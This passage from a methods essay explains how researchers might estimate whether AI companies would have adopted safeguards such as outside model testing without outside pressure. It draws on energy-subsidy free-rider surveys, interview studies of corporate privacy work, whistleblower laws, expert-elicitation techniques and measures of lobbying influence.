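The fair comparison is between the first two rows. The customers' answers implied 42 percent free riding, while the model of their behaviour implied 27 percent. If the model was right, customers understated the rebates' effect by 15 percentage points. The two-step answers in Graham and Coppock's study also understated the effect being measured, but the Nigerian business owners in McKenzie's study overstated it.

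The gap could also be due to chance, because the model's 80 percent confidence interval ran from 48 to 98 percent. The survey's interval ran from 54 to 62 percent, but it accounted only for sampling error. Other ways of scoring contradictory answers gave figures from 39 to 60 percent, so the scoring rule mattered more than sampling error. PWP and Evergreen Economics later complained that evaluators in this field often report such results to two decimal places, which implies precision the results lack.

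Buller and colleagues combined the first two estimates into a figure of 65 percent, giving the survey more weight, and added 10 points for spillover. The total of 75 percent matched the fourth method's estimate, which they took as some confirmation. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose the weights and the spillover figure partly by judgment, and the dealer survey had a margin of error of plus or minus 30 points. None of the four methods was a randomized experiment, so the comparison shows that the survey's figure was plausible but can't establish that it was correct.

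### Critics and defenders

Some of the critics' objections are familiar from other fields: people give answers that make them look good or justify past decisions, and they may not know what they would have done. Subsidy recipients may also want the programme to continue, which gives them a reason to exaggerate its influence. Violette and Rathbun noted that this last bias was not widely documented.

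A survey about a current subsidy may also miss the influence of earlier ones. PWP and Evergreen Economics described an evaluation in which a utility asked large business customers about the influence of both its current and its earlier programmes. The evaluator credited 56 percent of the year's savings to the current programme and 8.5 percent to customers' experience with earlier ones, and attributed 35 percent to free riding. If the survey had asked only about the current programme, the 8.5 percent might have been counted as free riding too.

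At a second utility, more than half of the savings attributed to free riders came from equipment that customers installed after an energy audit. The utility had paid for such audits, some years earlier, so its advice may have persuaded customers who later remembered the decision as their own.

Regulators have disagreed about whether the estimates are good enough to use. Pennsylvania's commission called them "inexact at best" and told utilities to use them to improve programmes but not to claim savings. In 2010, New York adopted a rule crediting every programme with 90 percent of its measured savings. This avoids arguments over survey answers, but it applies the same rate to subsidies that changed nearly every purchase and those that changed hardly any.

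Defenders reply that the method's problems are well known and that careful evaluators can reduce them. Violette and Rathbun reported that the evaluator Rick Ridge and colleagues argued that critics should not judge a well-designed series of questions by the failings of a crude one, and that every alternative has biases too. They have a point about the alternatives. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* describes rebates in Northern California for which a naive statistical analysis linked participation with *higher* electricity use. Households may buy new appliances when their need for electricity is growing anyway, and a model that omits this will wrongly attribute the increase to the rebate.

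Cook argued in *Attribution Methodology Wars* that the best method depends on the programme. Statistical models need many participants and comparable non-participants. Surveys suit programmes with few participants or with unusual projects, such as changes to a large factory's production process, especially when evaluators also interview sellers and consult project records. AI safeguards fall into the second group. But Cook's argument is about which method is feasible, and a shortage of comparable companies does not make insiders' answers more accurate.

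### What a study of AI safeguards can borrow

The most useful practice to borrow may be fixing the scoring rule before the interviews. A researcher who decides afterwards how to treat "don't know", or which of two conflicting answers to believe, can change the result a lot without noticing. Researchers should also publish the result under at least one other reasonable rule. If one rule implies a 30 percent chance that the company would have acted anyway and another implies 65 percent, readers need to know that the interviews did not settle the question.

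The follow-up for contradictory answers also transfers easily. Suppose an engineer says there was an 80 percent chance that her company would have had outside testing by the following June without any pressure, but then calls the ministry's request decisive. The interviewer can read both answers back to her. She may explain that the request determined the date, or that it settled an argument about how much access the testers would get. Either explanation is more useful than a score of 50 percent.

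An interviewer can also adapt the question of when customers first heard about the rebate, by asking how far the plan had progressed when the engineer first learned that anyone outside wanted testing. This is a better test than the date of the ministry's letter, since staff may have expected the request for months before it arrived.

For an AI company, an outside testing organization is in a position similar to an equipment seller's. It may know when the company first asked about its services, what access the company offered and whether the talks had stalled before the public criticism began. Its staff did not attend the company's internal meetings, but they may keep dated emails about the same decision. Because they also have an interest in selling more testing, their opinions about what persuaded the company should be treated more cautiously than their records.

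Violette and Rathbun also described *historical tracing*, which they considered best suited to major policy decisions such as the adoption of a new building code. The researcher builds a detailed chronology from documents and interviews, compares the accounts of people with different interests, and checks several possible causes against the facts. She can work backwards from the outcome to see whether it can be traced to the programme, or forwards from the programme to see what it led to.

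A study of safeguards should work both backwards from the safeguard and forwards from the campaign for it. Working backwards from outside testing, for example, could show that the campaign had little to do with its adoption. Working forwards could reveal effects elsewhere, such as a rival that changed its plans. It would also include campaigns that achieved nothing, which a researcher who starts only from adopted safeguards would miss.

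Historical tracing has to be combined with another method, such as expert judgement, to produce a number. In Arizona, evaluators used 14 years of regulatory documents to reconstruct how a utility's programme and other influences had affected the construction of new homes. They gave the results to two panels of experts, who estimated how many homes in 2010 were built using particular practices and how many would have been without the programme. A panel could make similar estimates for an AI safeguard, though its members might rely on the same news stories and so make the same mistake.

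### What does not carry over

An energy evaluator usually wants an average, and a free-rider share of 40 percent can describe a group of 742 customers reasonably well even if many individual answers are wrong. For one company's decision, 40 percent can only be a probability. Interviewing every frontier AI company would still cover only a handful of decisions, and those decisions were not independent.

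Safeguards are also less standardised than energy-saving equipment. Evaluators can compare motors and furnaces in kilowatt-hours, and a buyer can name the cheaper model she would otherwise have chosen. Safeguards have no agreed unit for adding two weeks of outside testing to a promise to delay a dangerous model. Some energy evaluators estimate what a recipient would have done without a subsidy from what buyers typically do. This method would not work well for safeguards, because other AI companies face much of the same outside pressure, so their behaviour does not show what a company would do without it.

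The greatest difference may be that AI companies receive no fixed subsidy. Subsidies have definite amounts and eligibility rules, so researchers can sometimes measure their effect without asking participants what they would have done otherwise. In *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, Boomhower and Davis (2014) compared households just either side of the thresholds that determined their subsidy, and found that larger subsidies drew more of them into the programme. No such threshold separates nearly identical AI companies that received slightly different amounts of criticism.

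Subsidy recipients and AI companies can also have opposite incentives. A business that wants its rebates to continue has reason to say that they mattered, while an AI company that opposes a new law has reason to say that pressure did not. Applying even a well-established correction for exaggeration among subsidy recipients could therefore make an AI study less accurate.

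## Choosing respondents and conducting the interviews

The researcher's first job is to work out who took part in the decision and who saw it from outside. An evaluator of energy subsidies can usually find the one manager who decided to buy the subsidized motors, but the decision to let outsiders test an AI model is shared among engineers, lawyers, product managers and executives. Officials and campaigners also see parts of the process from outside the company.

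### Who took part, who could have refused, and who heard later

Documents are a better starting point for finding respondents than the company's recommendations, because a company will naturally suggest people who tell its story well. Meeting invitations, drafts, budget approvals and letters from officials contain names. The researcher can sort the people named into those who took part in the decision, those who could have blocked it, and those who only heard of it later.

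People who only heard about the decision later have no direct evidence about Y(0), the outcome without outside pressure, so the researcher should leave out their estimates. It is still worth interviewing a few of them to learn what story circulates inside the company. If a participant's account matches that story phrase for phrase, she may be repeating it rather than remembering what happened.

Researchers can easily overlook the people who could have blocked the safeguard, since someone who raised no objection leaves little trace. But whether it would have been adopted without outside pressure depends heavily on them. Suppose outside testing needed the consent of the head of research, the general counsel and the chief executive, and each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing without any pressure. The chance that all three would have agreed is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, if they decided independently,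 and 80 percent if they always decided the same way. An engineer who knows only that the head of research was keen may say 80 percent without thinking about the other two.

The sample should also vary by rank, by function and by side. In the invented case of outside testing, it might include these people:

| Respondent | What she can probably describe | What she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who designed the testing | When work began and where it stalled | Why executives approved it |
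| Product or finance manager | The budget, and what a delayed release would cost | How serious the safety concerns were |
| Executive who could have refused | Her own objections and what overcame them | Earlier plans that never reached her |
| Employee who left before the pressure began | How far the plan had progressed by then | Anything that happened afterwards |
| Ministry official | What the ministry asked for, and when | What the company had already planned |
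| Campaigner | What the campaign demanded and how the company replied | Arguments inside the company |

Employees who left early are especially useful respondents. They have not spent years hearing colleagues retell the story, and they may remember a plan that everyone else now describes in light of its outcome.

If only 25 people were involved, the researcher should approach all of them and publish how many in each group refused. She should also ask all respondents to name someone who would disagree with them. Otherwise, a chain of recommendations can stay within one circle of friends.

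### Two studies of privacy work

Two interview studies of how American companies handle personal data show why rank matters. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* reports interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. These executives described privacy as a matter of keeping customers' trust and treated the law as a minimum. They also readily credited outside pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had become an active privacy regulator, from new state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and from advocates and journalists, who had started paying attention.

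In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) asked whether what the privacy officers described reached the people who build the products. Over 16 months, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and other technologists, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. Many of the technologists thought privacy meant encrypting data or giving users notice. At many of their companies, the checklists and assessments that the officers had described for building privacy into products did not exist or were not used. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company.

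A reader could conclude from the first study alone that outside pressure had changed how companies design products, or from the second alone that it had mostly produced paperwork. The privacy officers knew why the company had adopted a policy, and the engineers knew whether anyone followed it. A study of AI safeguards needs both kinds of knowledge, because a company may adopt a policy of outside testing and then give the testers too little time to do anything useful.

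Rank may not explain the whole difference. The studies covered different companies in different years, the officers were leaders in their field, and Waldman did not claim that the technologists were a representative sample. Waldman concluded that the officers' vision had not yet spread through their companies, so the officers could still have described it honestly. Bamberger and Mulligan later widened their research. They told Solove, a law professor who interviewed them about their 2015 book, that they had done more than 100 interviews in five countries, including some with regulators and with engineers at the same firms.

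The privacy studies also show a problem with asking the person in charge of a safeguard. According to Waldman's summary, some of the privacy officers owed their jobs to FTC enforcement actions against their employers. Such an officer cannot remember the company before the pressure, and without that pressure she would not have been there to argue for privacy.

Yahoo's history shows how an insider's truthful answer could mislead a researcher. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that led to the imprisonment of a dissident journalist, Shi Tao. Lawsuits, widespread criticism and a hostile congressional hearing followed. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this resistance to the staff and programmes that Yahoo had built up in the meantime, since the law had not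 changed. One of those staff could truthfully say that nobody outside had told the company to fight. But Yahoo may have had a team willing to fight only because of the earlier criticism. The interviewer should therefore ask when and why the company created the respondent's post.

### Anonymity in a small field

All but one of Waldman's interviewees wanted some anonymity. Waldman agreed on a description with each of them, such as "a coder at a large technology company". Several wanted no description attached to their comments on company policy, because people in the industry change jobs often and they might want to return to a former employer.

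Frontier AI is a small field. "The head of safety at a leading AI company" describes perhaps half a dozen people, and colleagues can recognise an anecdote even when the public cannot. The researcher can identify respondents only by which side they were on, let them check their quotations, and publish probabilities by group rather than by individual. In a study of one named company, colleagues may still recognise a respondent despite these steps, and the interviewer should tell her so before she agrees to take part.

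Courts can also override a promise of confidentiality. Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed the recordings, and the college eventually had to surrender some of them. State attorneys general are already demanding documents from OpenAI, so researchers should assume that someone could demand their notes too. They can reduce the risk by keeping names apart from transcripts and deleting whatever they don't need.

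A respondent whose company has approved the interview can share documents and need not worry about her manager finding out. But the company may have chosen her, briefed her, and sent a press officer to sit in. A respondent who speaks without approval may be franker, but she is taking a risk and may have a grievance. Ideally, a study would include both kinds of respondent, get most of its records from the approved interviews, and report the two groups' estimates separately.

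### What former staff have signed

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Vox reported at the time that the agreement also forbade signers from revealing that it existed. After the press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

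Agreements not to criticise a company could bias a study even if no one lies, because former employees who sign them can still praise the company. Suppose five of ten former employees think the company would have adopted a safeguard without outside pressure, and five think it would not. If three of the second group decline to be interviewed because of what they signed, five of the remaining seven will say the company would have adopted it anyway, or 71 percent instead of 50.

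The interviewer should ask every former employee whether any agreement limits what she can say. A refusal to answer is worth recording. A "no" proves little if the agreement forbids her to mention it. Nobody should press a respondent to break a contract. She may still be able to confirm a date that is already public, or suggest someone else to ask.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

AI staff have more legal protection than they did in 2024, but it does little for someone talking to a researcher. The main state law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act's safety rules, or to bar them by contract from doing so. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report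 to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Under an older California law, any employee can report a violation of SB 53 to the government.

Neither list includes researchers. SB 53 would usually not cover the subject of the interview either, because an account of why a company adopted outside testing seldom reveals a danger that meets the Act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. An interviewer who mentions the Act to reassure a nervous respondent may mislead her.

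The protection also has gaps that affect who will agree to talk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear which employees count as "responsible" for these risks, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue. The law does not cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. A researcher who wants to know how outside testing works may need to interview these contractors, who have more reason than most to refuse.

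SB 53 also requires courts to consider a counterfactual question. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that the dismissal "would have occurred for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made the report. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than courts usually apply in civil cases. The burden therefore falls on the party with the records and the motive to say "we would have done it anyway". A researcher cannot impose that burden, but she can similarly give little credit to an executive's claim that a safeguard was coming when the company could produce a dated plan and does not.

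No equivalent federal law for AI staff existed when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unlike SB 53, these protections would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The amendment would also protect contractors. Even if Congress passes it, respondents will need their own legal advice before discussing confidential decisions with a researcher.

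### The order of the interview

The interviewer should first ask what happened and only at the end ask how likely the safeguard would have been without outside pressure. No experiment has tested the whole sequence. The evidence for its steps comes from separate studies of memory and judgment, and some steps have much better support than others.

Before the interview, the researcher builds a dated timeline from documents. One source is the justification that SB 53 requires large developers to publish within 30 days of any material change to their frontier safety policy (the "frontier AI framework"). The respondent first sketches the order of events from memory, and then she and the researcher compare her version with the documents. If she saw the documents first, the researcher could not tell what she remembered from what she had just read.

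Robert Belli and colleagues tested a similar idea in 1998 on people in a long-running survey of American families. They randomly assigned some people to an ordinary list of questions and others to a calendar on which they placed events such as moves and jobs, then compared the answers with what the same people had said a year earlier. The calendar produced better reports of moves, income and weeks of unemployment, but it also led people to report too many jobs. Those calendars relied on memory alone, and there is good reason to add documents, since memory can be wrong even about one's own views, as it was for the students asked about busing.

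The next step is to ask for process facts. Open requests work better than a series of narrow questions. If the interviewer says "Take me through the meeting where this came up," the respondent can mention a rejected budget that the interviewer did not know to ask about. Police interviewers use a more developed version of this method called the *cognitive interview*, in which a witness pictures the scene again, reports everything she can, and sometimes goes through events in a different order. Amina Memon and colleagues combined the experiments on cognitive interviews in 2010 and found that the method produced many more correct details and slightly more errors. Most of those experiments tested memories that were hours or days old, while an executive may be recalling a meeting from two years ago.

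Then the interviewer asks which way the respondent leans on the counterfactual and what evidence would show that she is wrong. An engineer who thinks testing would have happened anyway might say she would change her mind if finance had already cut the budget. The researcher can then check whether it had. This step has the least experimental support, and I would include it mainly for the leads it produces. It is also useful to know if a respondent can't name anything that would change her mind, because she may be relying on a general belief about the company.

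After that, the interviewer asks for the strongest case for the opposite answer. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a similar step in 1988 with 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and three possible diagnoses. The researchers told some of them which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probability they would have given each diagnosis without knowing that. Fewer of this group showed hindsight bias if they first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

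It is probably enough to ask respondents for one good reason why the safeguard would have been adopted without outside pressure and one why it would not. In experiments that Lawrence Sanna and colleagues published in 2002, people asked to list many ways an event could have turned out differently became *more* convinced that its outcome had been likely. They apparently found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Tetlock and Lebow found the opposite danger in their missile-crisis experiment, where detailed alternatives seemed likelier than they should have.

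The respondent answers the carefully worded question about the counterfactual only now, giving a probability and a range. The range needs explaining, since "60 percent" already expresses uncertainty. The interviewer can ask how low and how high her answer might go if she could read every relevant email in the company. An engineer who says 60 percent with a range of 55 to 65 is claiming to know nearly everything that matters, while one who gives a range of 20 to 90 is admitting that she never learned what the executives thought.

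To estimate the length of a delay, the interviewer can use a method that Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested on epidemiologists and ecologists in 2010. The respondent gives the shortest realistic delay, the longest, and her best guess, then says how confident she is that the true delay falls within that range. Experts who chose their own confidence level in this way seemed less overconfident than those asked for an interval at a set level, such as 80 percent. They were still somewhat overconfident. When the researchers adjusted their intervals to a common level of 80 percent, the intervals contained the true value about 68 percent of the time.

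### Private estimates, discussion and revision

Each insider knows part of the story, so it can help to let them learn from one another before they settle on a number, but they may just follow the most senior person. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to let people share what they know while avoiding this problem. Participants privately send an organiser their estimates and reasons. The organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and everyone revises their estimate in private, usually over two or more rounds. The organiser then takes the mean or median of the final answers.

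Suppose five insiders put the chance that their company would have adopted outside testing without pressure at 30, 40, 60, 85 and 90 percent, for an average of 61. In an anonymous exchange, the person who said 30 explains that finance had rejected the budget in February. The two engineers who gave the highest estimates did not know this, and they lower them to 60 and 65. If nobody else changes their estimate, the average falls to 51. Sharing that fact between parts of the company is more useful than the new average.

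In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 16 comparisons between Delphi and a simple average of separate individuals' estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five cases, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion. Each participant researches the question and answers privately, the group compares and debates the answers, and everyone then answers again in private. The discussion is meant to bring out different readings of the question and evidence that some participants lack, and the group does not have to agree. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried the protocol with 76 participants in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities and events concerning Australia's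 Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the true values, the combined group estimates were nearly always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round improved both.

Those tests used questions with known answers, and the participants had little reason to prefer one answer to another. Nobody can check estimates of Y(0) against a true value, and five colleagues who believe the same mistaken account of their company will not correct it by exchanging numbers. If their estimates move closer together, the researcher should check the recorded reasons, which are the only way to tell whether the change came from a new fact or mere conformity.

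Delphi is probably more practical than IDEA when respondents come from rival companies, or from a company and the campaign against it, because they can take part without meeting or learning who else is involved. A group from a single team can talk more freely, but only if each member has already given a private estimate. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell how many independent opinions she started with.

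### Officials, scholars and documents in one room

*Critical oral history* is a slower group method that James Blight and Janet Lang developed for studying decisions about war. It brings together former officials who took part in a decision and scholars who have studied it, and everyone reads declassified documents beforehand. Scholars can use the documents to challenge an official's memory, and the official can explain what they left out. At one such conference in Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov told the American participants that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed short-range nuclear weapons during the missile crisis. This astonished several people there, including Robert McNamara, who had been US defence secretary during the crisis.

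In April 2005 Blight and Lang applied the method to a counterfactual at a conference in the US state of Georgia. They asked whether President Kennedy, if he had lived, would have sent American combat troops into Vietnam as President Johnson did in 1965. The former officials included Thomas Hughes, who had run the State Department's intelligence bureau, and Bill Moyers, a former aide to Johnson. They argued with historians over a thick collection of documents and recordings of White House conversations. Blight, Lang and David Welch published the discussions in *Vietnam If Kennedy Had Lived*.

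The participants had good evidence on both sides. In November 1961 Kennedy refused to send combat troops, against the advice of most of his senior advisers, and in October 1963 he approved a plan to bring home 1,000 military advisers by the end of the year. But a month earlier he had told a television interviewer that withdrawing from Vietnam would be a great mistake. Pre-election politics could explain either the remark, as his supporters might argue, or the withdrawal plan, as sceptics might. The plan was also based on the assumption that the war was going well.

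The conference left its participants divided, but it narrowed a vague argument about Kennedy's character to a question about how he behaved when advisers pressed him to use force, which the documents could partly answer. Blight and his colleagues thought this record suggested that Kennedy would have withdrawn. Sceptics could reply that he had never faced the choice Johnson faced in 1965, when South Vietnam was close to collapse.

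A similar meeting about a safeguard might include the engineer who proposed it, the executive who approved it, the official who asked for it and a campaigner, all with access to the drafts and letters. The researcher could compare how the company handled this safeguard with how it handled earlier proposals that nobody outside was demanding. She should collect each participant's estimate privately before and after the meeting, because a good speaker can persuade the others without having any new information.

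The method works best once people have retired and archives have opened. Former officials in their seventies have less to lose by speaking openly than a safety manager who may apply for a job at a rival company next year, and companies rarely open their archives. A researcher could record interviews now, agree with each respondent on when to release them, and hope to hold the meeting later. Many documents will be gone by then unless someone arranges to keep them.

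### Asking before the rule arrives

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking before the outcome is known. Hindsight cannot distort an insider's answers about a decision her company has not yet made, and she still has the current plans and budgets at hand. So when a rule is coming, researchers can record what companies expect to do with it and without it.

New York's RAISE Act shows how this would work, and how easily a researcher can start too late. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it mainly requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million to also register and publish a safety framework. New York opened registration on 10 November 2026. A week later, the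 state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The researcher first has to find something the RAISE Act might change. Asking whether a company would publish a safety framework without RAISE would reveal little, because California's SB 53 already requires one. Incident-reporting deadlines are a better subject, since SB 53 generally gives companies 15 days and RAISE gives them three. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, so the researcher also has to specify which other laws respondents should assume are still in force.

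The outcome must be something the researcher will be able to observe. Serious incidents may be too rare to count, and New York exempts the reports from its public records law. It would be more practical to ask about a written procedure that the company is willing to show her:

> Suppose the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. What is the chance that by 30 June the company will have a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to a government within 72 hours? Now suppose New York had never considered such a law, while California's and Illinois's laws stayed the same. What would the chance be then?

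The second half is worded "had never considered" because Congress might still override the Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such proposal in the House in June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress cancelled RAISE at the last minute, a company that had spent 2026 preparing might keep its new procedure, which would make it look as if the company had never needed the law.

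The best time to ask insiders whether their company would have adopted a safeguard without New York's bill was before the legislature passed it. By December 2026, the companies have had months to prepare, so insiders have to partly imagine what would have happened without the bill. Researchers could still ask early enough about the Senate draft, which would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

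If RAISE takes effect, the researcher will be able to check only the first of the two answers, but the check is still useful. An insider who gave a 95 percent chance to a procedure her company never adopted understands the company less well than she thought, so her other answer deserves less trust.

Advance answers can also be unreliable. Respondents may use them to express an opinion, as Trump's weaker supporters seem to have done before the verdict, and an executive who is lobbying against a law may use them to argue that it is unnecessary. The researcher can ask several people separately, collect the plans and budgets that support their answers, and deposit everything in an archive that will keep it sealed until an agreed date. An executive can't use a sealed answer for lobbying, but may still give the official line out of habit.

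A year later, the researcher can ask the same people to recall what they had expected. Suppose an engineer wrote in advance that her company had a 40 percent chance of adopting the procedure without the law, and now remembers writing 70 percent. The difference shows the size and direction of the change in her memory. With enough such pairs, researchers could measure how AI insiders' memories drift, rather than inferring it from studies of students reading about the Gurkhas. The field now lacks such a measurement.

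## Comparing respondents whose interests are opposed

When a campaigner and an engineer give opposite accounts of why a company adopted a safeguard, it would be arbitrary to assume the truth lies halfway between them, because one of them may know more. Scholars of lobbying are used to groups claiming impact while decision makers claim independence, so they have looked for methods that don't depend on either side's word.

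### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür sorted these methods into three approaches. The most common in studies of the European Union is *process tracing*, in which the researcher follows the steps from what a group wanted, through its contacts with decision makers and their responses, to the final decision. Its main weakness is that private lobbying leaves gaps in the record. The researcher needs interviews to fill them, and the people easiest to reach may have a stake in one version of events.

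Process tracing also lacks an agreed standard for judging how much influence a group had. Dür described a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. No fund was set up, and the forum got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The study still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür thought that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Both judgments depend on what would have happened without the forum. If governments would never have agreed on a fund anyway, the forum changed little.

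In the *attributed influence* approach, researchers ask people how influential a group was, usually in a survey. This is cheap, and the answers can reflect channels of influence the researchers never thought of. But it measures perceptions. A trade association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organize against it. Outside experts may repeat published studies, or the common belief that big companies are powerful.

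Christensen (2022) added in *Studying expert influence* that few people know first-hand who influenced a specific decision, a limitation that matters a great deal for safeguards. Surveys work better for general questions. Researchers asked more than 2,000 Australian officials, for example, whether academic research had changed policy in their area. But officials can overstate the influence of research because they like to appear guided by evidence. Staff at an AI company might similarly prefer to credit an outside safety researcher's argument rather than the threat of a law.

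*Preference attainment* compares what each side wanted with what happened. In a version that Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used to study EU legislation, a group's influence is

|g − s| − |g − f|,

where g is the outcome the group wanted, s is the decision maker's starting position and f is its final one. Suppose a campaign wanted outside testers to have six weeks with each new model. The company planned one week in January and settled on two in June. The campaign's score is |6 − 1| − |6 − 2|, or one week.

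This calculation uses the January plan as a substitute for the outcome without pressure. The campaign may have gained two weeks if the company would otherwise have dropped the plan, but it gained nothing if the engineers would have extended the plan to two weeks on their own. An investor who wanted no outside testing would score |0 − 1| − |0 − 2|, or minus one week, even if the company would have agreed to four weeks without the investor's objections. Dür called this problem counteractive lobbying, where a group that seems to have lost may have prevented an outcome it would have liked even less.

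A related method for measuring influence, *paired comparisons*, takes two actors at a time and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome, or half a point to each if they were equally close. Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts illustrated it with the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The United States scored much lower than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil exporters. Dür was suspicious of the method because it penalizes actors with extreme positions even if they moved the outcome a long way. If the final testing period were closer to two weeks than six, a ministry that asked for two would outrank a campaign that asked for six, even if the campaign had done all the persuading.

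Dür concluded that process tracing probably understates influence and preference attainment probably overstates it, so a study that uses both may correct some of the error. This is *triangulation*, checking one source against others whose errors have different causes. The methods can still disagree. If a campaign got exactly what it asked for but the researcher finds no sign that anyone at the company read its letters, she should look for a private contact she has missed, and for somebody else who wanted the same thing, instead of reporting "moderate influence".

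Documents can sometimes settle such a question. Christensen recommended using software like a plagiarism checker to find passages in a final decision that were copied from earlier advice. A researcher with successive drafts of the company's testing policy could compare them with the ministry's letter, the campaign's demands and the testing organization's proposals. If a sentence from the ministry's letter first appears in the May draft, somebody at the company was probably working from that letter in May.

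Copied text is evidence about who shaped the wording, not that the company would otherwise have had no policy. People also copy text to reject it, and a conversation can change a policy without leaving a shared phrase. Christensen had similar reservations about counting citations, because officials may cite an expert report only to make a decision look well founded.

### The actor, the others and the researcher

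In 1999 Arts and Verschuren published a method that combines testimony with process tracing. They called it the EAR instrument, after its three perspectives: *ego*, *alter* and *researcher*. In *How to Assess the European Union's Influence in International Affairs*, Schunz (2010) considered it arguably the most advanced method for assessing what non-governmental groups achieve in complex international negotiations.

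The researcher first chooses the key topics, the levels at which people made decisions, and the key respondents. She asks the group under study what it thinks it achieved (the ego perspective). She then asks other important participants, including opponents, what they think the group achieved (the alter perspective). Finally, she compares the group's goals with the outcome and examines how the decision came about, to correct misperceptions on either side.

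Choosing topics matters because "outside testing" involves several decisions, and a campaign may have influenced only some of them. The table applies the method to the invented campaign, using a rule fixed in advance. Influence is *strong* if a dated record shows that the company changed its plan in response to the campaign and someone on another side agrees. It is *partial* if the record fits the campaign's claim but something else could also explain the change, and *none found* if the record points to another source.

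| Decision | Campaigner | Other respondents | Records | Campaign's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To have outside testing | "We won it" | The engineer says it was already planned; the official credits the ministry | Finance rejected the budget in February and restored it in May, after both the ministry's request and the criticism | Partial |
| To start in June | "They were desperate to stop the bad press" | A product manager agrees | A May message moves the launch from the following year to June "because of the coverage" | Strong |
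| To allow two weeks | "We pushed them up from one" | The engineer and the official both credit the ministry | The policy copies a sentence from the ministry's letter | None found |
| To let testers publish | "That was our demand" | The testing organization says it insisted on this | The organization's January proposal already contains the clause, and the company had accepted it | None found |

A single question about the campaign's overall influence would not have revealed most of this. The campaigner is right about the date, may be right about the budget, and seems to be claiming credit for other people's work in the last two rows. The engineer is right that testing was already planned, but she leaves out the rejected budget.

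The researcher's own judgment is the weakest part of the method. Like the respondents, she has theories, and if she formed her view of the process from the same interviews, it is hardly independent of their accounts. One remedy is to have a colleague rate the records before reading any transcripts.

Schunz, who adapted the method to study the EU, set out five conditions that must all hold before a researcher can claim influence. The first four are that someone interacted with the target, did so on purpose, acted before the target changed, and at least partly got what they wanted. The fifth, the absence of "auto-causation", is that the target did not change entirely for reasons of its own.

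That last condition is close to the question about Y(0) but easier to meet. If a company had a 90 percent chance of adopting testing anyway, public criticism might still have contributed to the decision. Schunz could count this as influence, though the criticism probably made no difference to whether testing happened. The requirement that the pressure come first is too strict, because it excludes pressure that a company only expected, even if expecting it decided the outcome. A study of safeguards therefore needs the counterfactual question as well as an influence rating.

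### Four patterns of agreement

Once the researcher has answers from a company and from those who pressured it, she can compare whom each side credits for the safeguard. Any of four simple patterns can arise, even when everyone is honest.

| Pattern | What it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides credit the pressure | The company would probably not have acted by that date (Y(0) = 0), especially if saying so costs it something | Both remember the same dramatic weeks and have forgotten a quieter plan that was already under way |
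| Both sides deny that pressure mattered | The company would probably have acted anyway (Y(0) = 1), especially if the officials or campaigners would have liked the credit | The company acted on pressure it expected, so neither side remembers a demand |
| Each side credits itself | Both did real work; the pattern says little about Y(0) | Each saw mainly its own part, and the safeguard may have needed both |
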